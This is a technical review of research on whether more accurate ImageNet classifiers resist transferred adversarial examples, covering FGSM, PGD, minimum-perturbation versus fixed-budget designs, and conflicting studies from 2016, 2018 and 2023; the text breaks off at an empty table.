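# Does higher clean accuracy reduce vulnerability to transferred adversarial examples?

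## What is a transferred adversarial example, and how is resistance to it measured?

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered very slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. An attacker can compute the alteration on their own model and send the result to a different model whose parameters they don't have. If that model also misclassifies it, as often happens, the input is a transferred adversarial example. Researchers have known about this effect since 2013, and it matters for security because the owners of many deployed systems keep their models secret. It is less clear whether a model that makes fewer mistakes on ordinary images also makes fewer on transferred adversarial examples. Published studies disagree, partly because researchers built the attacks differently and partly because they counted successes differently.

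### Classifiers and clean accuracy

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, computes a score for each class on a fixed list, and predicts the class with the highest score. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with very many adjustable values called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability and large when it does not.

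Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and it means little unless the dataset is named. The usual benchmark version of ImageNet has 1,000 categories, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Many networks take these images as crops of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, which makes 150,528 numbers per image. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and 3,072 numbers per image. In *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) measured eight well-known networks on ImageNet. Clean accuracy ranged from 57% for AlexNet, a 2012 design, to 75% for ResNet-152. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five highest scores, was 80% and 92% for the same two networks.

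### Small changes and how to measure them

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates adversarial examples with a picture of a panda. The network labels the original correctly but gives a wrong label to a copy that looks identical to the human eye. Whether a change fools a network depends much more on its direction than on its size. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which first reported adversarial examples in deep networks, used MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, for some of its experiments. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, an adversarial change with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them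 correctly.

"Small" needs a definition all the same, and there are two common ones. Write δ for the perturbation, the list of changes to the individual pixel values. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, and its ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can rank the same two perturbations in opposite order. In a 224 by 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, changing one value from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation of size 1 in both norms. Shifting every value by 16/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.06 but an ℓ2 norm of about 24. Most transfer experiments on ImageNet limit the ℓ∞ norm, and 16/255 is a common limit. Some papers write this limit as 16 because they use the 256 brightness levels of a normal image file.

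### The attack as an optimisation problem

An attacker who accepts such a limit, the perturbation budget ε, faces a well-defined problem. Given an image x with true class y, find the image x′ within the budget on which the model f has the highest loss:

$$\max_{x'} \; L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

Here p stands for the chosen norm, and the pixel values of x′ must also stay within the valid range. An attack keeps the model's parameters fixed and changes the pixels to increase the loss, whereas training changes the parameters to reduce the loss on fixed images. Both can use gradients. The input gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes, and a computer can calculate it about as easily as the gradient for the parameters.

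The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

For each pixel value, the attacker checks only whether raising it would raise or lower the loss, then moves it by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other change within the same ℓ∞ budget could raise it more (leaving aside pixels already at the edge of their range). The linear case also shows how changes too small to notice can add up. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, the attack shifts the output by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε, and an ImageNet crop has 49 times as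 many values as a CIFAR-10 picture. On MNIST, with a large budget of 0.25, FGSM made one of the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues tested misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

Real networks are not linear, so one long step along the gradient at the starting point can miss. The obvious repair is to take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD; papers also call it I-FGSM, IGSM or the basic iterative method. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, slightly adapted, each step is

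$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection: whenever a step carries the image outside the budget, Π moves it back to the nearest allowed point. For the ℓ∞ norm this only means clipping each pixel value to within ε of its original. A typical recent setting is ten steps of 1.6/255 for a budget of 16/255. Some versions start from the clean image and others from a random point within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses lay close together. They took this as evidence that an attacker who has only gradients to work with will not do much better than PGD. It remains a conjecture, though one with good experimental support.

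### White-box and transfer attacks

Both formulas need the gradients of some model. If that model is also the one under attack, the attack is called white-box. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the example on a source model and then tries it on a target model without using the target's gradients. (Much of the literature calls the source the "surrogate" and the target the "victim".) Query attacks, which are a separate subject, also work without the target's gradients, but they send the target many queries and use its outputs to guide the attack. As Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, a defender can detect query attacks by monitoring for long runs of near-identical images. A transfer attack doesn't produce these runs. However, the usual transfer experiment gives the attacker a large advantage, because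 the source and target are trained on the same public dataset.

A transfer attack is usually weaker than a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model's parameters. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, and it was 46% accurate under their strongest white-box attacks and 64% accurate under transfer attacks. A model can therefore seem safe against transferred examples and still fail badly under a white-box attack.

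An attack's success on the source model also doesn't predict its success on the target. In a benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) crafted examples on ResNet-50 and tested them on VGG-16, an older network. One-step FGSM caused errors on 49.2% of the examples on ResNet-50 and 54.6% on VGG-16. The iterative version caused errors on 99.6% on ResNet-50 but only 36.5% on VGG-16. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) reported the same pattern in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* and suggested that iterative attacks may overfit to the source model's parameters. Changing the attack therefore changes how hard the test is for every target, even with ε held constant.

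Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack requires a particular wrong answer, such as "ostrich" for a picture of a bus. Targeted attacks are strictly harder because many directions lead out of the correct class and few lead into a chosen one. Most work on transfer, and nearly all of the evidence on accuracy, concerns untargeted attacks. A targeted attack can also be scored as an untargeted one. One attack that Kurakin and colleagues used steers each image towards the class to which the source model assigns the lowest probability, but their transfer tests counted any error by the target model as a success.

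### How researchers discovered transfer

Szegedy and colleagues expected adversarial examples to be specific to one training run. To test this, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two disjoint halves and trained small networks on each. For each test image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that would make a network trained on the first half misclassify it. They then gave the perturbed images to a network of the same design trained on the second half, which misclassified 5.9% of them.

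This result is not impressive by itself, because the second network already got 2.1% of the unaltered test images wrong, and 2.4% when the images carried random noise of about the same strength as the attack. But enlarging the same perturbations from a standard deviation of 0.062 to 0.1, without changing their direction, raised the second network's error to 43%, while random noise of the larger size caused an error of only 2.7%. The two networks had no training images in common, yet the direction that was harmful for one was also harmful for the other. The original perturbations were only just large enough to fool the first network, which made them too small to show this.

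A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues reported that models fooled by the same adversarial example tend to give the same wrong answer. They crafted examples on a deep network and tested them on a much simpler linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same digit 84.6% of the time. If the mistakes were unrelated and spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, the figure would be about 11%. The researchers took this agreement as a sign that the models had learned similar, largely linear functions.

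### Smallest perturbation or fixed budget

The increase from 5.9% to 43% came only from changing the perturbation size, so any comparison of transfer has to specify how large the perturbations may be. Experimenters have done this in two ways.

In a minimum-perturbation design, the experimenter enlarges the perturbation until the source model misclassifies the image, then tests that image on the target models. Szegedy and colleagues used this design, as did Rozsa and colleagues on ImageNet. It gives a sensible measure of the source's own robustness to white-box attack, since a network that needs a larger perturbation before it errs is more robust, at least against that attack. It is less suited to measuring transfer, because the size of the perturbation varies with the source. In one example from Rozsa and colleagues, a photograph of a tiger shark, the attack changed pixel values by at most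 1 level out of 255 to make VGG-16 err. For the more accurate ResNet-152, it needed changes of up to 9 levels, and the perturbation's ℓ2 norm was ten times as large.

Suppose a third network misclassifies the shark once the image has moved 5 levels in a direction that is harmful to all three networks. The example from ResNet-152 fools it, but the one from VGG-16 does not. The only difference is that the ResNet-152 attack moved the image 9 levels and the VGG-16 attack stopped at 1, but someone who saw only the results would conclude that attacks from accurate networks transfer better, or that VGG-16 has little in common with the third network. Rozsa and colleagues attributed the better transfer from their most accurate networks to the stronger perturbations.

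Comparisons between targets are less affected, because networks that receive the same images from the same source face the same test, whatever the size of the perturbations. But the test is mild, since an image that lies only just across the source's decision boundary will fool another network only if that network's boundary runs in almost the same place. For this reason, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, chose attacks that use the full perturbation allowed and push the image as far past the source's boundary as they can.

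In the fixed-budget design, every source gets the same ε and the attacker uses all of it. Zhao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both allow 16/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. This makes the comparison between sources fairer, and most work since about 2017 follows this pattern, but the result depends on the ε that the experimenter picked. Differences between targets appear only at intermediate budgets, because a tiny budget fools none of them and a huge one fools them all. Transfer can also rise steeply with ε. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled it from 8 to 16 levels, the number of examples that fooled the source grew by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the target grew by more than 20%. A ranking of targets at one budget may not hold at another, so a study that reports results at several budgets is more informative than one that reports a single figure.

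### What to divide by

Two people can draw opposite conclusions from one set of results, even with the same images, attack and ε. Suppose model A correctly classifies 700 of 1,000 test images before any attack, and model B 850. An experimenter then uses a third network to craft adversarial versions of the images and tests both models on them. Model A misclassifies 600 of these and model B 550. Suppose also that the images a model already got wrong stay wrong.

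| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 700 | 850 |
| Wrong before the attack | 300 | 150 |
| Wrong after the attack | 600 | 550 |
| Newly wrong | 300 | 400 |
| Raw error after the attack | 60% | 55% |
| Transfer rate (newly wrong ÷ correct before) | 43% | 47% |

The more accurate model, B, has the lower raw error under attack. But B began with 150 fewer mistakes, and the attack destroyed a larger share of its correct answers than of A's, so B is more vulnerable by transfer rate. Both measures are legitimate. An operator who expects attacks and has to choose a model should take B, because it will give fewer wrong answers in total. Someone who wants to know whether accuracy brings resistance needs the transfer rate, because raw error also includes the mistakes each model made before the attack.

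The two counts can differ widely in practice. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with their least-likely-class method at ε = 16 and tested the resulting images on its successor, Inception v4. Inception v4 misclassified 27% of all 1,000 adversarial images, but only 9% of those that Inception v3 had classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The attack made Inception v3 misclassify practically every image, so the second count leaves out little except pictures it got wrong from the start, about 22% of the total if its usual accuracy held for this sample. Roughly 200 of Inception v4's 270 errors were therefore on those pictures, and most of these errors probably occurred because the pictures were hard to classify, with little effect from the attack.

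Researchers still differ on what to divide by when calculating how often adversarial examples fool the target. Wang and colleagues divide by all adversarial examples. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) lists the "fooling rate" as the most popular measure, which divides by only the examples that fooled the source. Neither formula excludes images that the target misclassified even before the attack, so both can count those errors as successful attacks unless the experimenter filters the images beforehand. Zhao and colleagues filter them by using 5,000 images that all four of their networks classify correctly. Rozsa and colleagues did the same with 10,000 images and eight networks.

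A common set of this kind is the cleanest basis for comparing targets, but it has its own bias because it excludes every image that only the better models classify correctly. Suppose that A's 700 correct images are all among B's 850, and that the attack succeeds on 120 of the 150 that only B classified correctly, which is plausible if those images are difficult and B was barely correct on them. B's other 280 losses are then among the 700 shared images, so its loss rate is 40% against A's 43%, and the more accurate model again appears more resistant.

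## Why did the first large ImageNet studies reach opposite conclusions?

In 2016, Rozsa and colleagues concluded from eight ImageNet networks that more accurate networks are also more robust to adversarial examples. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested 18 networks and reported that more accurate networks were generally less robust. Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, measured 283 networks and found that accuracy and robustness rose together. All three groups computed minimum perturbations with full access to the attacked network's gradients, so their main conclusions are about robustness to white-box attacks. Only the 2016 and 2018 studies also tested whether adversarial examples made for one network fooled another.

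### Eight networks in 2016

Rozsa and colleagues used ten training images from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and all eight networks classified these images correctly. They attacked each network with three methods that need little computation. Each method moves an image along one direction until the network misclassifies it. FGSM changes every pixel value by the same amount. The fast gradient value method follows the raw gradient, so pixels with more influence on the loss change more. The hot/cold method lowers the score of the correct class and raises that of the highest-scoring incorrect class. This method produced an adversarial example for practically every image, and the other two also had high success rates.

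With all three methods, the more accurate networks generally needed larger perturbations in both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. For the tiger shark photograph, the largest change was 3 levels for GoogLeNet and 5 for ResNet-50, which placed them between VGG-16 and ResNet-152. The four networks were therefore in the order of their clean accuracy. Rozsa and colleagues suggested that more accurate networks learn features that separate the classes better, which would improve both accuracy and robustness.

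The eight networks provide less evidence than their number suggests because they fall into roughly three levels of clean accuracy: AlexNet at 57%, the two VGG networks and two versions of GoogLeNet between 67% and 69%, and the three ResNets between 73% and 75%. The networks at each level also differ in design from those at the others, and design can matter a lot. For the shark, GoogLeNet needed a perturbation almost four times as long in ℓ2 as VGG-16 did, although their accuracies differ by only 0.6 percentage points. The choice of training images is another reason for doubt. A network that fits its training images very closely may keep its decision boundary further from them than from new images, and the deeper networks may have fitted them more closely.

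For the transfer test, Rozsa and colleagues gave each network's adversarial examples to the other seven. The rates were highest between close relatives. With FGSM they were as follows:

| Pair | Transfer rate | Rate in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 to VGG-19 | 29.00% | 27.59% |
| GoogLeNet, Berkeley version to Princeton version | 14.23% | 12.88% |
| ResNet-101 to ResNet-50 | 12.13% | 7.97% |

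Adversarial examples made on AlexNet almost never fooled another network. The other two attacks transferred less than FGSM, with a highest rate of 9.99%, for hot/cold examples made on ResNet-152 and tested on AlexNet. According to Rozsa and colleagues, FGSM transferred better because it changes even the pixels that hardly matter to the source model by the full amount, and some of those pixels may matter to another network.

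These rates have the flaw that the shark example illustrated. More accurate source networks produced larger perturbations, which transfer better simply because they are larger. AlexNet was the least accurate network and, if it followed the general trend, needed the smallest perturbations, so the other networks received images that had hardly changed.

The same problem affects the difference between 12.13% and 7.97% in the ResNet pair. ResNet-101 may be harder to fool than ResNet-50, or its examples may be larger. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the network that resists better as a target also produces the stronger attack as a source. A fairer comparison tests examples from one source on several targets. The hot/cold examples from ResNet-152 fooled AlexNet more often than they fooled any other network, which is some evidence that higher accuracy helps. However,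 this result comes from one source and one attack, and AlexNet differs from the other networks in much more than its accuracy.

Size can't explain everything. Suppose two networks had the same harmful direction for every image and differed only in how far the image had to move in that direction before the network misclassified it. For each image, the example from the network with the more distant boundary would then fool the other network, so the two transfer rates in the table would add up to at least 100%. The VGG rates add up to 57% and the ResNet rates to 20%. So for at least roughly 80% of the images, neither ResNet's example fooled the other ResNet. Even closely related networks often had different harmful directions, or at least different ones for perturbations this small.

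Rozsa and colleagues judged the security threat from transfer to be "moderate, at most". They added that many systems average predictions over several image crops or networks, which should reduce the threat further. Their judgment holds for perturbations that barely fool the source model, but an attacker has no reason to keep perturbations that small. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which used a fixed perturbation budget of 16/255, VGG-16 misclassified 54.6% of the FGSM examples generated on ResNet-50.

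In their survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Akhtar and Mian (2018) nevertheless repeated the finding that clean accuracy and robustness are linked, and noted that Cubuk and colleagues had also reported a correlation between the two. Their short account of the eight networks leaves out the effect of perturbation size on transfer.

### Eighteen networks in 2018

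Su and colleagues chose networks from seven families. Clean accuracy ranged from 41.5% for the smallest MobileNet, which was designed for phones, to 82.7% for NASNet, whose building blocks came from an automated search. They drew 1,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set and, for each network, excluded those it already misclassified. In the main comparison, they ran targeted attacks, searching for the smallest perturbation that made the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class.

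An iterative version of FGSM provided the ℓ∞ distance. The ℓ2 distance came from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the squared length of the perturbation plus a penalty that grows as the target class's score falls further below the highest other score. CLEVER provided a measure that doesn't depend on any particular attack, a statistical estimate of a lower bound on the minimum perturbation.

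On all three measures, they found that distance fell in a straight line as the logarithm of the classification error fell. For ℓ∞ the fitted law is

$$d_\infty = \big[\,2.9 \cdot \ln(1 - \text{accuracy}) + 6.2\,\big] \times 10^{-2}$$

with pixel values from 0 to 1 and accuracy as a fraction. Each halving of the error lowers the distance by 2.9 × ln 2 × 10⁻², or about 0.02, which is five brightness levels out of 255. The law gives these distances for five of the networks:

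| Network | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ distance from the fitted law, in levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.9% | 9.6 |
| VGG-16 | 71.5% | 6.5 |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 80.4% | 3.8 |
| NASNet | 82.7% | 2.8 |

Su and colleagues fitted this line to only six of the 18 networks, the five above and VGG-19, because these formed the Pareto frontier. A network is on the frontier if no other network in the set is both more accurate and more robust. Robustness therefore has to fall with each increase in accuracy along the frontier, because otherwise the more accurate network would also be more robust, and its neighbour would not be on the frontier. A line through these networks slopes downwards whatever the relation among all 18, so the slope can't serve as evidence that higher accuracy reduces robustness in general. The frontier does show that the most accurate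 network was not also the most robust, because a network that was both would have been the only one on it.

The relationship between accuracy and robustness is less clear for the networks off the frontier. A mid-sized MobileNet with 59.1% accuracy was among the most vulnerable on every measure, while AlexNet, which is slightly less accurate, was the most robust. Within the ResNet family, accuracy rose from 75.6% at 50 layers to 77.8% at 152, and robustness, measured by ℓ∞ distance, also rose slightly with depth. Su and colleagues concluded that a network's architecture matters more than its size for robustness.

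They also checked whether the result came from testing each network on a different set of images. Only 327 of the 1,000 images survived when they required all 18 networks to be correct. The fitted ℓ∞ law on these images was steeper, with coefficients of 4.3 and 8.5, so the downward trend on the frontier doesn't come from the choice of images. (They print the same pair of coefficients for attacks towards the least likely class, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

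Their explanation for the trade-off conflicts with the one from 2016. To tell many breeds of dog apart, a network has to react to small differences, and this sensitivity may also let small perturbations change its answer. They cited a concurrent proof that accuracy and robustness can conflict in a simple constructed setting. Both explanations are plausible after the fact. Classes could become better separated on average while the nearest boundaries move closer, and neither study measured average separation and distance to the nearest boundary separately.

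### The transfer matrices

Su and colleagues also tested all 306 ordered pairs of different networks among the 18. They arranged the results in matrices with a row for each source model and a column for each target model. Each cell gives the share of the source's adversarial examples that the target misclassified, including examples that had failed to fool the source.

For this test they switched to very large fixed budgets. For iterative FGSM they used 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which correspond to 25.5, 51 and 76.5 levels out of 255. These are 1.6 to almost 5 times the usual limit of 16 levels. At 0.3 the attack can turn a medium grey pixel either dark or light, so the change is easy to see. That budget is also about 27 times the minimum distance that the fitted law gives for NASNet.

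With perturbations this large, iterative FGSM examples transferred between networks of the same family (ResNets of different depths, DenseNets, or the two VGG networks) with success rates close to 100%. Rates between families were often much lower, except that examples from the VGG networks fooled the other networks well under every attack. Transfer was not always mutual, since examples from Inception-v2 did poorly on the VGG networks even though examples from VGG-16 transferred very well to Inception-v2. Su and colleagues concluded that, VGG aside, most adversarial examples transfer only within their source's family.

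Transfer rates also depended on the attack. One-step FGSM transferred best, followed by iterative FGSM and then the Carlini–Wagner attack, roughly the reverse of their order of strength as white-box attacks. Carlini–Wagner minimizes the perturbation, so its examples tend to stop close to the source model's decision boundary, much like the 2016 examples. A setting that pushes them further past the boundary improved transfer slightly.

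In 2016, Rozsa and colleagues found that examples from the ResNets, their most accurate networks, were generally the most transferable. Under the fixed perturbation budgets of Su and colleagues, the best sources were the VGG networks, with accuracies of about 71%, even though 11 of the 18 networks were more accurate. We would expect this difference if perturbation size had given the accurate sources their advantage in the 2016 study. But the attacks and some of the networks also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of perturbation size.

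The matrices provide much less evidence about accurate targets. Su and colleagues did not fit a line relating transfer success to the target's accuracy. They removed images that the source misclassified but do not describe doing the same for the target, so each cell can include errors that the target would have made without any attack. The smallest MobileNet misclassifies 58.5% of unmodified validation images, which raises the rates throughout its column. Image size also affects the rates, because targets whose input size differed from the source's received slightly altered images. Su and colleagues cropped images for networks with smaller inputs and added a white border for networks with larger ones, since resizing an adversarial image weakens the attack considerably.

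### 283 networks in 2023

By the time of the third study, many of the best image classifiers were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another, whereas older convolutional networks slide small filters across the image. Linsley and colleagues tested 283 networks: 127 convolutional networks, 123 vision transformers, 15 hybrids, 14 networks that they had trained to rely on the same image features as people, and four adversarially trained ResNets.

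They took 1,000 validation images, each from a different class, and attacked every network on every image. They used untargeted PGD in the ℓ2 norm with three steps, and ran a binary search for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded. For each network, they averaged the perturbation length over all images. The rank correlation between this average and clean accuracy was 0.70. Rank correlation compares only the order of the networks, so a value of 1 would mean that a more accurate network always needed a larger average perturbation.

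The most accurate network, a very large vision transformer from the EVA family, had a clean accuracy of 89.57%. Its minimum perturbation was comparable to that of the adversarially trained ResNets, although the network was about 22 percentage points more accurate. Vision transformers as a group took larger perturbations to fool than convolutional networks did.

The EVA network also allows a test of the 2018 law outside the range of accuracies it was fitted to. The fitted distance reaches zero when ln(1 − accuracy) equals −6.2/2.9, or at an accuracy of 88.2%. Rounding in the printed coefficients could shift this point by about 0.6 percentage points either way. At EVA's accuracy of 89.57%, the law gives a distance of −0.0036, or about minus one brightness level.

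A negative distance is meaningless, and a distance of zero would mean that an image already lies on the decision boundary. The use of targeted attacks in 2018 doesn't explain the law's failure. An image that reaches a chosen wrong class is also misclassified, so the smallest untargeted perturbation can't be larger than the smallest targeted one. If the targeted distance were zero, the untargeted distance would be zero too, and the EVA network would have been the easiest of all to fool. The failure doesn't make the 2018 measurements false, but it does mean that the law can't be used to predict distances for later networks.

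The 2023 result also has a weakness. The search procedure Linsley and colleagues published has no step that removes images the network misclassifies before the attack. The prediction for such an image is wrong at every budget, so the search shrinks to its lower limit of 0.001 and the image adds almost nothing to the average. Suppose two networks need exactly the same perturbation on the images they classify correctly, but one has an accuracy of 70% and the other 90%. The second network's average would be 1.29 times the first's, purely because it misclassified fewer images before the attack. That difference is probably too small to put an ordinary network on a level with an adversarially trained one. But a rank correlation depends only on order, so small errors that all favour more accurate networks can raise it noticeably.

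### Where the disagreement comes from

The designs differ in almost every respect:

| | Rozsa and colleagues | Su and colleagues | Linsley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 8 | 18, with the law fitted to 6 | 283 |
| Highest clean accuracy | 75% | 82.7% | 89.57% |
| Images | 10,000 from training set | 1,000 from validation set | 1,000 from validation set |
| Attack behind the main result | one direction per image | iterative | three PGD steps |
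| Goal of that attack | any error | random wrong class | any error |
| Minimum perturbation at higher accuracy | larger | smaller on the frontier | larger |
| Transfer test | at minimum perturbation | at budgets of 0.1 to 0.3 | none |

The choice of networks probably explains much of the difference between the 2018 and 2023 results. The networks tested in 2018 all date from 2017 or earlier, and none is a vision transformer. The 2023 pool includes many transformers and some networks trained on far more data, so higher accuracy there comes with other changes that could affect robustness. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı et al., 2025) compared 326 ImageNet models by the share of their clean accuracy that survives a white-box attack. Transformers trained on the larger version of ImageNet, which has about 21,000 classes, were more accurate than those trained on the standard version but less robust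 to these attacks. Adversarial training lowered accuracy and raised robustness. The correlation between accuracy and robustness therefore depends partly on the mix of networks tested.

But the choice of networks can't account for the conflict between 2016 and 2018, so the two groups must have measured different things. AlexNet, both VGG networks, GoogLeNet and the ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers appear in both studies, although Su and colleagues used a revised version of the ResNets. In the 2016 study, the ResNets were the most robust of the eight networks, but in the 2018 study AlexNet was more robust than any of the ResNets.

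One likely reason is the goal of the attack. Write r_t(x) for the smallest perturbation that moves image x into the wrong class t. An untargeted attack looks for the nearest wrong class, so its minimum is

$$r(x) = \min_{t \neq y} \; r_t(x)$$

where y is the correct class. An attack with random targets instead measures the average of r_t(x) over all wrong classes. These two quantities can rank networks in opposite orders. Imagine a task with three wrong classes. Network A has distances of 2, 10 and 12 to them, and network B has distances of 4, 5 and 6. Against untargeted attacks B is twice as robust, with 4 against 2, but with random targets A is ahead by 8 to 5. A network like AlexNet could confuse similar classes easily and still be hard to push into an unrelated one. Nobody can tell from the published results whether this happened, because the fitted laws of 2018 use only random or least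 likely targets.

Differences in attack strength are the other main possible explanation. An attack may miss smaller perturbations that would also work, so the smallest one it finds is only an upper limit on the true minimum, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. The 2016 methods followed a single direction, which works well only if the loss is nearly linear. If the deeper networks had more strongly curved losses, part of their apparent robustness came from the attack missing smaller perturbations. The iterative attacks of 2018 recompute the gradient at each step, so they should overestimate robustness less.

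Three PGD steps are also few for this purpose. Linsley and colleagues compared PGD with the much slower Carlini–Wagner attack on 100 networks and 100 images, and found a rank correlation of 0.71 between the two sets of minimum perturbations. The attacks broadly agree on which networks are robust, but individual networks can still rank quite differently under each. The group also reports a figure of 0.72 for PGD in the ℓ∞ norm, but it is unclear what this measures. They cite it in the main text as support for the claim that accuracy and robustness rise together, but describe it in the appendix as the correlation between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations.

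Image resolution biases the ℓ2 results of 2018 and 2023 in opposite directions. If every pixel value changes by the same amount, the ℓ2 norm grows with the square root of the number of values. The EVA network takes 336 by 336 pixel images, so the same change per pixel is 1.5 times as long as it would be at 224 by 224. Linsley and colleagues average the uncorrected ℓ2 length, which favours high-resolution networks, and these are often the more accurate ones. Su and colleagues corrected for input size by dividing by the number of pixels. Dividing by its square root would have cancelled the effect, so they overcorrected and made high-resolution networks such as NASNet look weaker. NASNet's input is 331 pixels wide and AlexNet's is 227, which gives an error of about 1.5 times between them. This is too small to create the trend by itself, since AlexNet's fitted ℓ2 distance is several times NASNet's,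 and the ℓ∞ law doesn't involve the correction.

Normalisation can distort the comparison in a similar way. Before an image enters a network, software usually subtracts an average from the pixel values and divides by a fixed number that varies between networks. If one network divides by 0.25 and another by 0.5, the same visible change is twice as large in the first network's units. Linsley and colleagues applied each network's own preprocessing before they computed the attack. Their search limits the budget to 10, but they report average perturbations of 14.69 and 23.95 for two ResNet-50 networks, so the search and the averages apparently use different units. If the averages were still in each network's own units, part of the ranking would reflect preprocessing.

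None of the three groups repeated another group's procedure on the same networks, so how much each cause contributed is a matter of judgement. The goal and strength of the attack are the most likely causes of the conflict between the 2016 and 2018 studies. The new kinds of network and the selection of frontier models probably matter more for the conflict between the 2018 and 2023 studies. The 2023 study covers the most networks and the highest accuracies, so it is the best evidence that fooling recent accurate networks takes larger white-box perturbations, but its figure of 0.70 probably overstates how closely accuracy and perturbation size are linked.

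### From minimum perturbation to transfer

Even a perfect measurement of minimum perturbations would not settle whether accurate networks resist transferred examples. The minimum perturbation of a target model is the distance to its decision boundary in the worst direction for that model. A transfer attack moves the image in a direction that an attacker computed on another network, and in that direction the boundary may be much further away. If the boundary is roughly flat near the image, the required length in the ℓ2 norm is

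$$d = \frac{r}{\cos\theta}$$

where r is the target's minimum perturbation and θ is the angle between the transferred perturbation and the target's own worst direction. The attack succeeds if its length exceeds d. For a random direction in an image with 150,528 values, cos θ is typically about 1/388, so random noise has to be several hundred times as long as the minimum perturbation. Transfer works because the worst directions of different networks are much closer to each other than random ones.

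Resistance to transfer thus depends on both r and cos θ, but the white-box studies measured only r. Suppose target A has a minimum perturbation r of 1 and a cos θ of 0.1, while target B has an r of 2 and a cos θ of 0.4. The transferred perturbation must have length 10 to fool A but only 5 to fool B. With a budget of 7, the attack fools B but not A, even though B is twice as robust by the measure all three studies used. This could easily happen in practice if B resembles the source model more closely than A does.

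Akhtar and Mian describe an analysis by Tramèr and colleagues which suggests that a defender may also be able to stop transferred examples from fooling a network that is still vulnerable to white-box attacks.

The minimum perturbation is enough on its own only when a target's true minimum is larger than the attacker's budget, because then no attack within that budget can succeed, wherever it comes from. Few ordinary networks come near this at the usual limit of 16 levels. The 2018 law gives average distances between 2.8 and 9.6 levels for the networks in its table, and those are for the harder targeted attack. The distances from 2023 can't guarantee this either, because a stronger attack might find smaller perturbations.

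A model that takes a slightly larger perturbation to fool can still be highly vulnerable to transferred examples. In 2018, Su and colleagues found that deeper ResNets were more accurate and took somewhat larger ℓ∞ perturbations to fool. Yet at a budget of 0.3, iterative FGSM examples made on a ResNet of one depth fooled ResNets of other depths nearly every time.

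## Given the same attack, do more accurate models make fewer errors?

More accurate models often make fewer errors when the attack comes from an ordinary convolutional network, but the ranking of the target models can change when it comes from a different kind of model. The direct test is to make one set of adversarial images with a single source model, attack and perturbation budget, run several target models on those images, and compare each model's errors with its clean accuracy. This test doesn't require measuring minimum perturbations and angles separately, because the number of errors reflects both.

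Four benchmarks published between 2023 and 2026 contain results relevant to this question. None was designed to study clean accuracy, so calculating the correlation between accuracy and errors usually requires combining transfer results from one paper with accuracies from another.

### One source and five targets

Wang and colleagues craft most of their untargeted examples on ResNet-50, from 1,000 images and with ε = 16/255. Their results tables give each target's errors but not its clean accuracy. Two other benchmarks list validation accuracies for networks of the same designs: Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, and Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*. Combining the three gives this table:

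| Target | Clean accuracy | Errors, I-FGSM from ResNet-50 | Errors, PGN from ResNet-50 | Errors, ATT from ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
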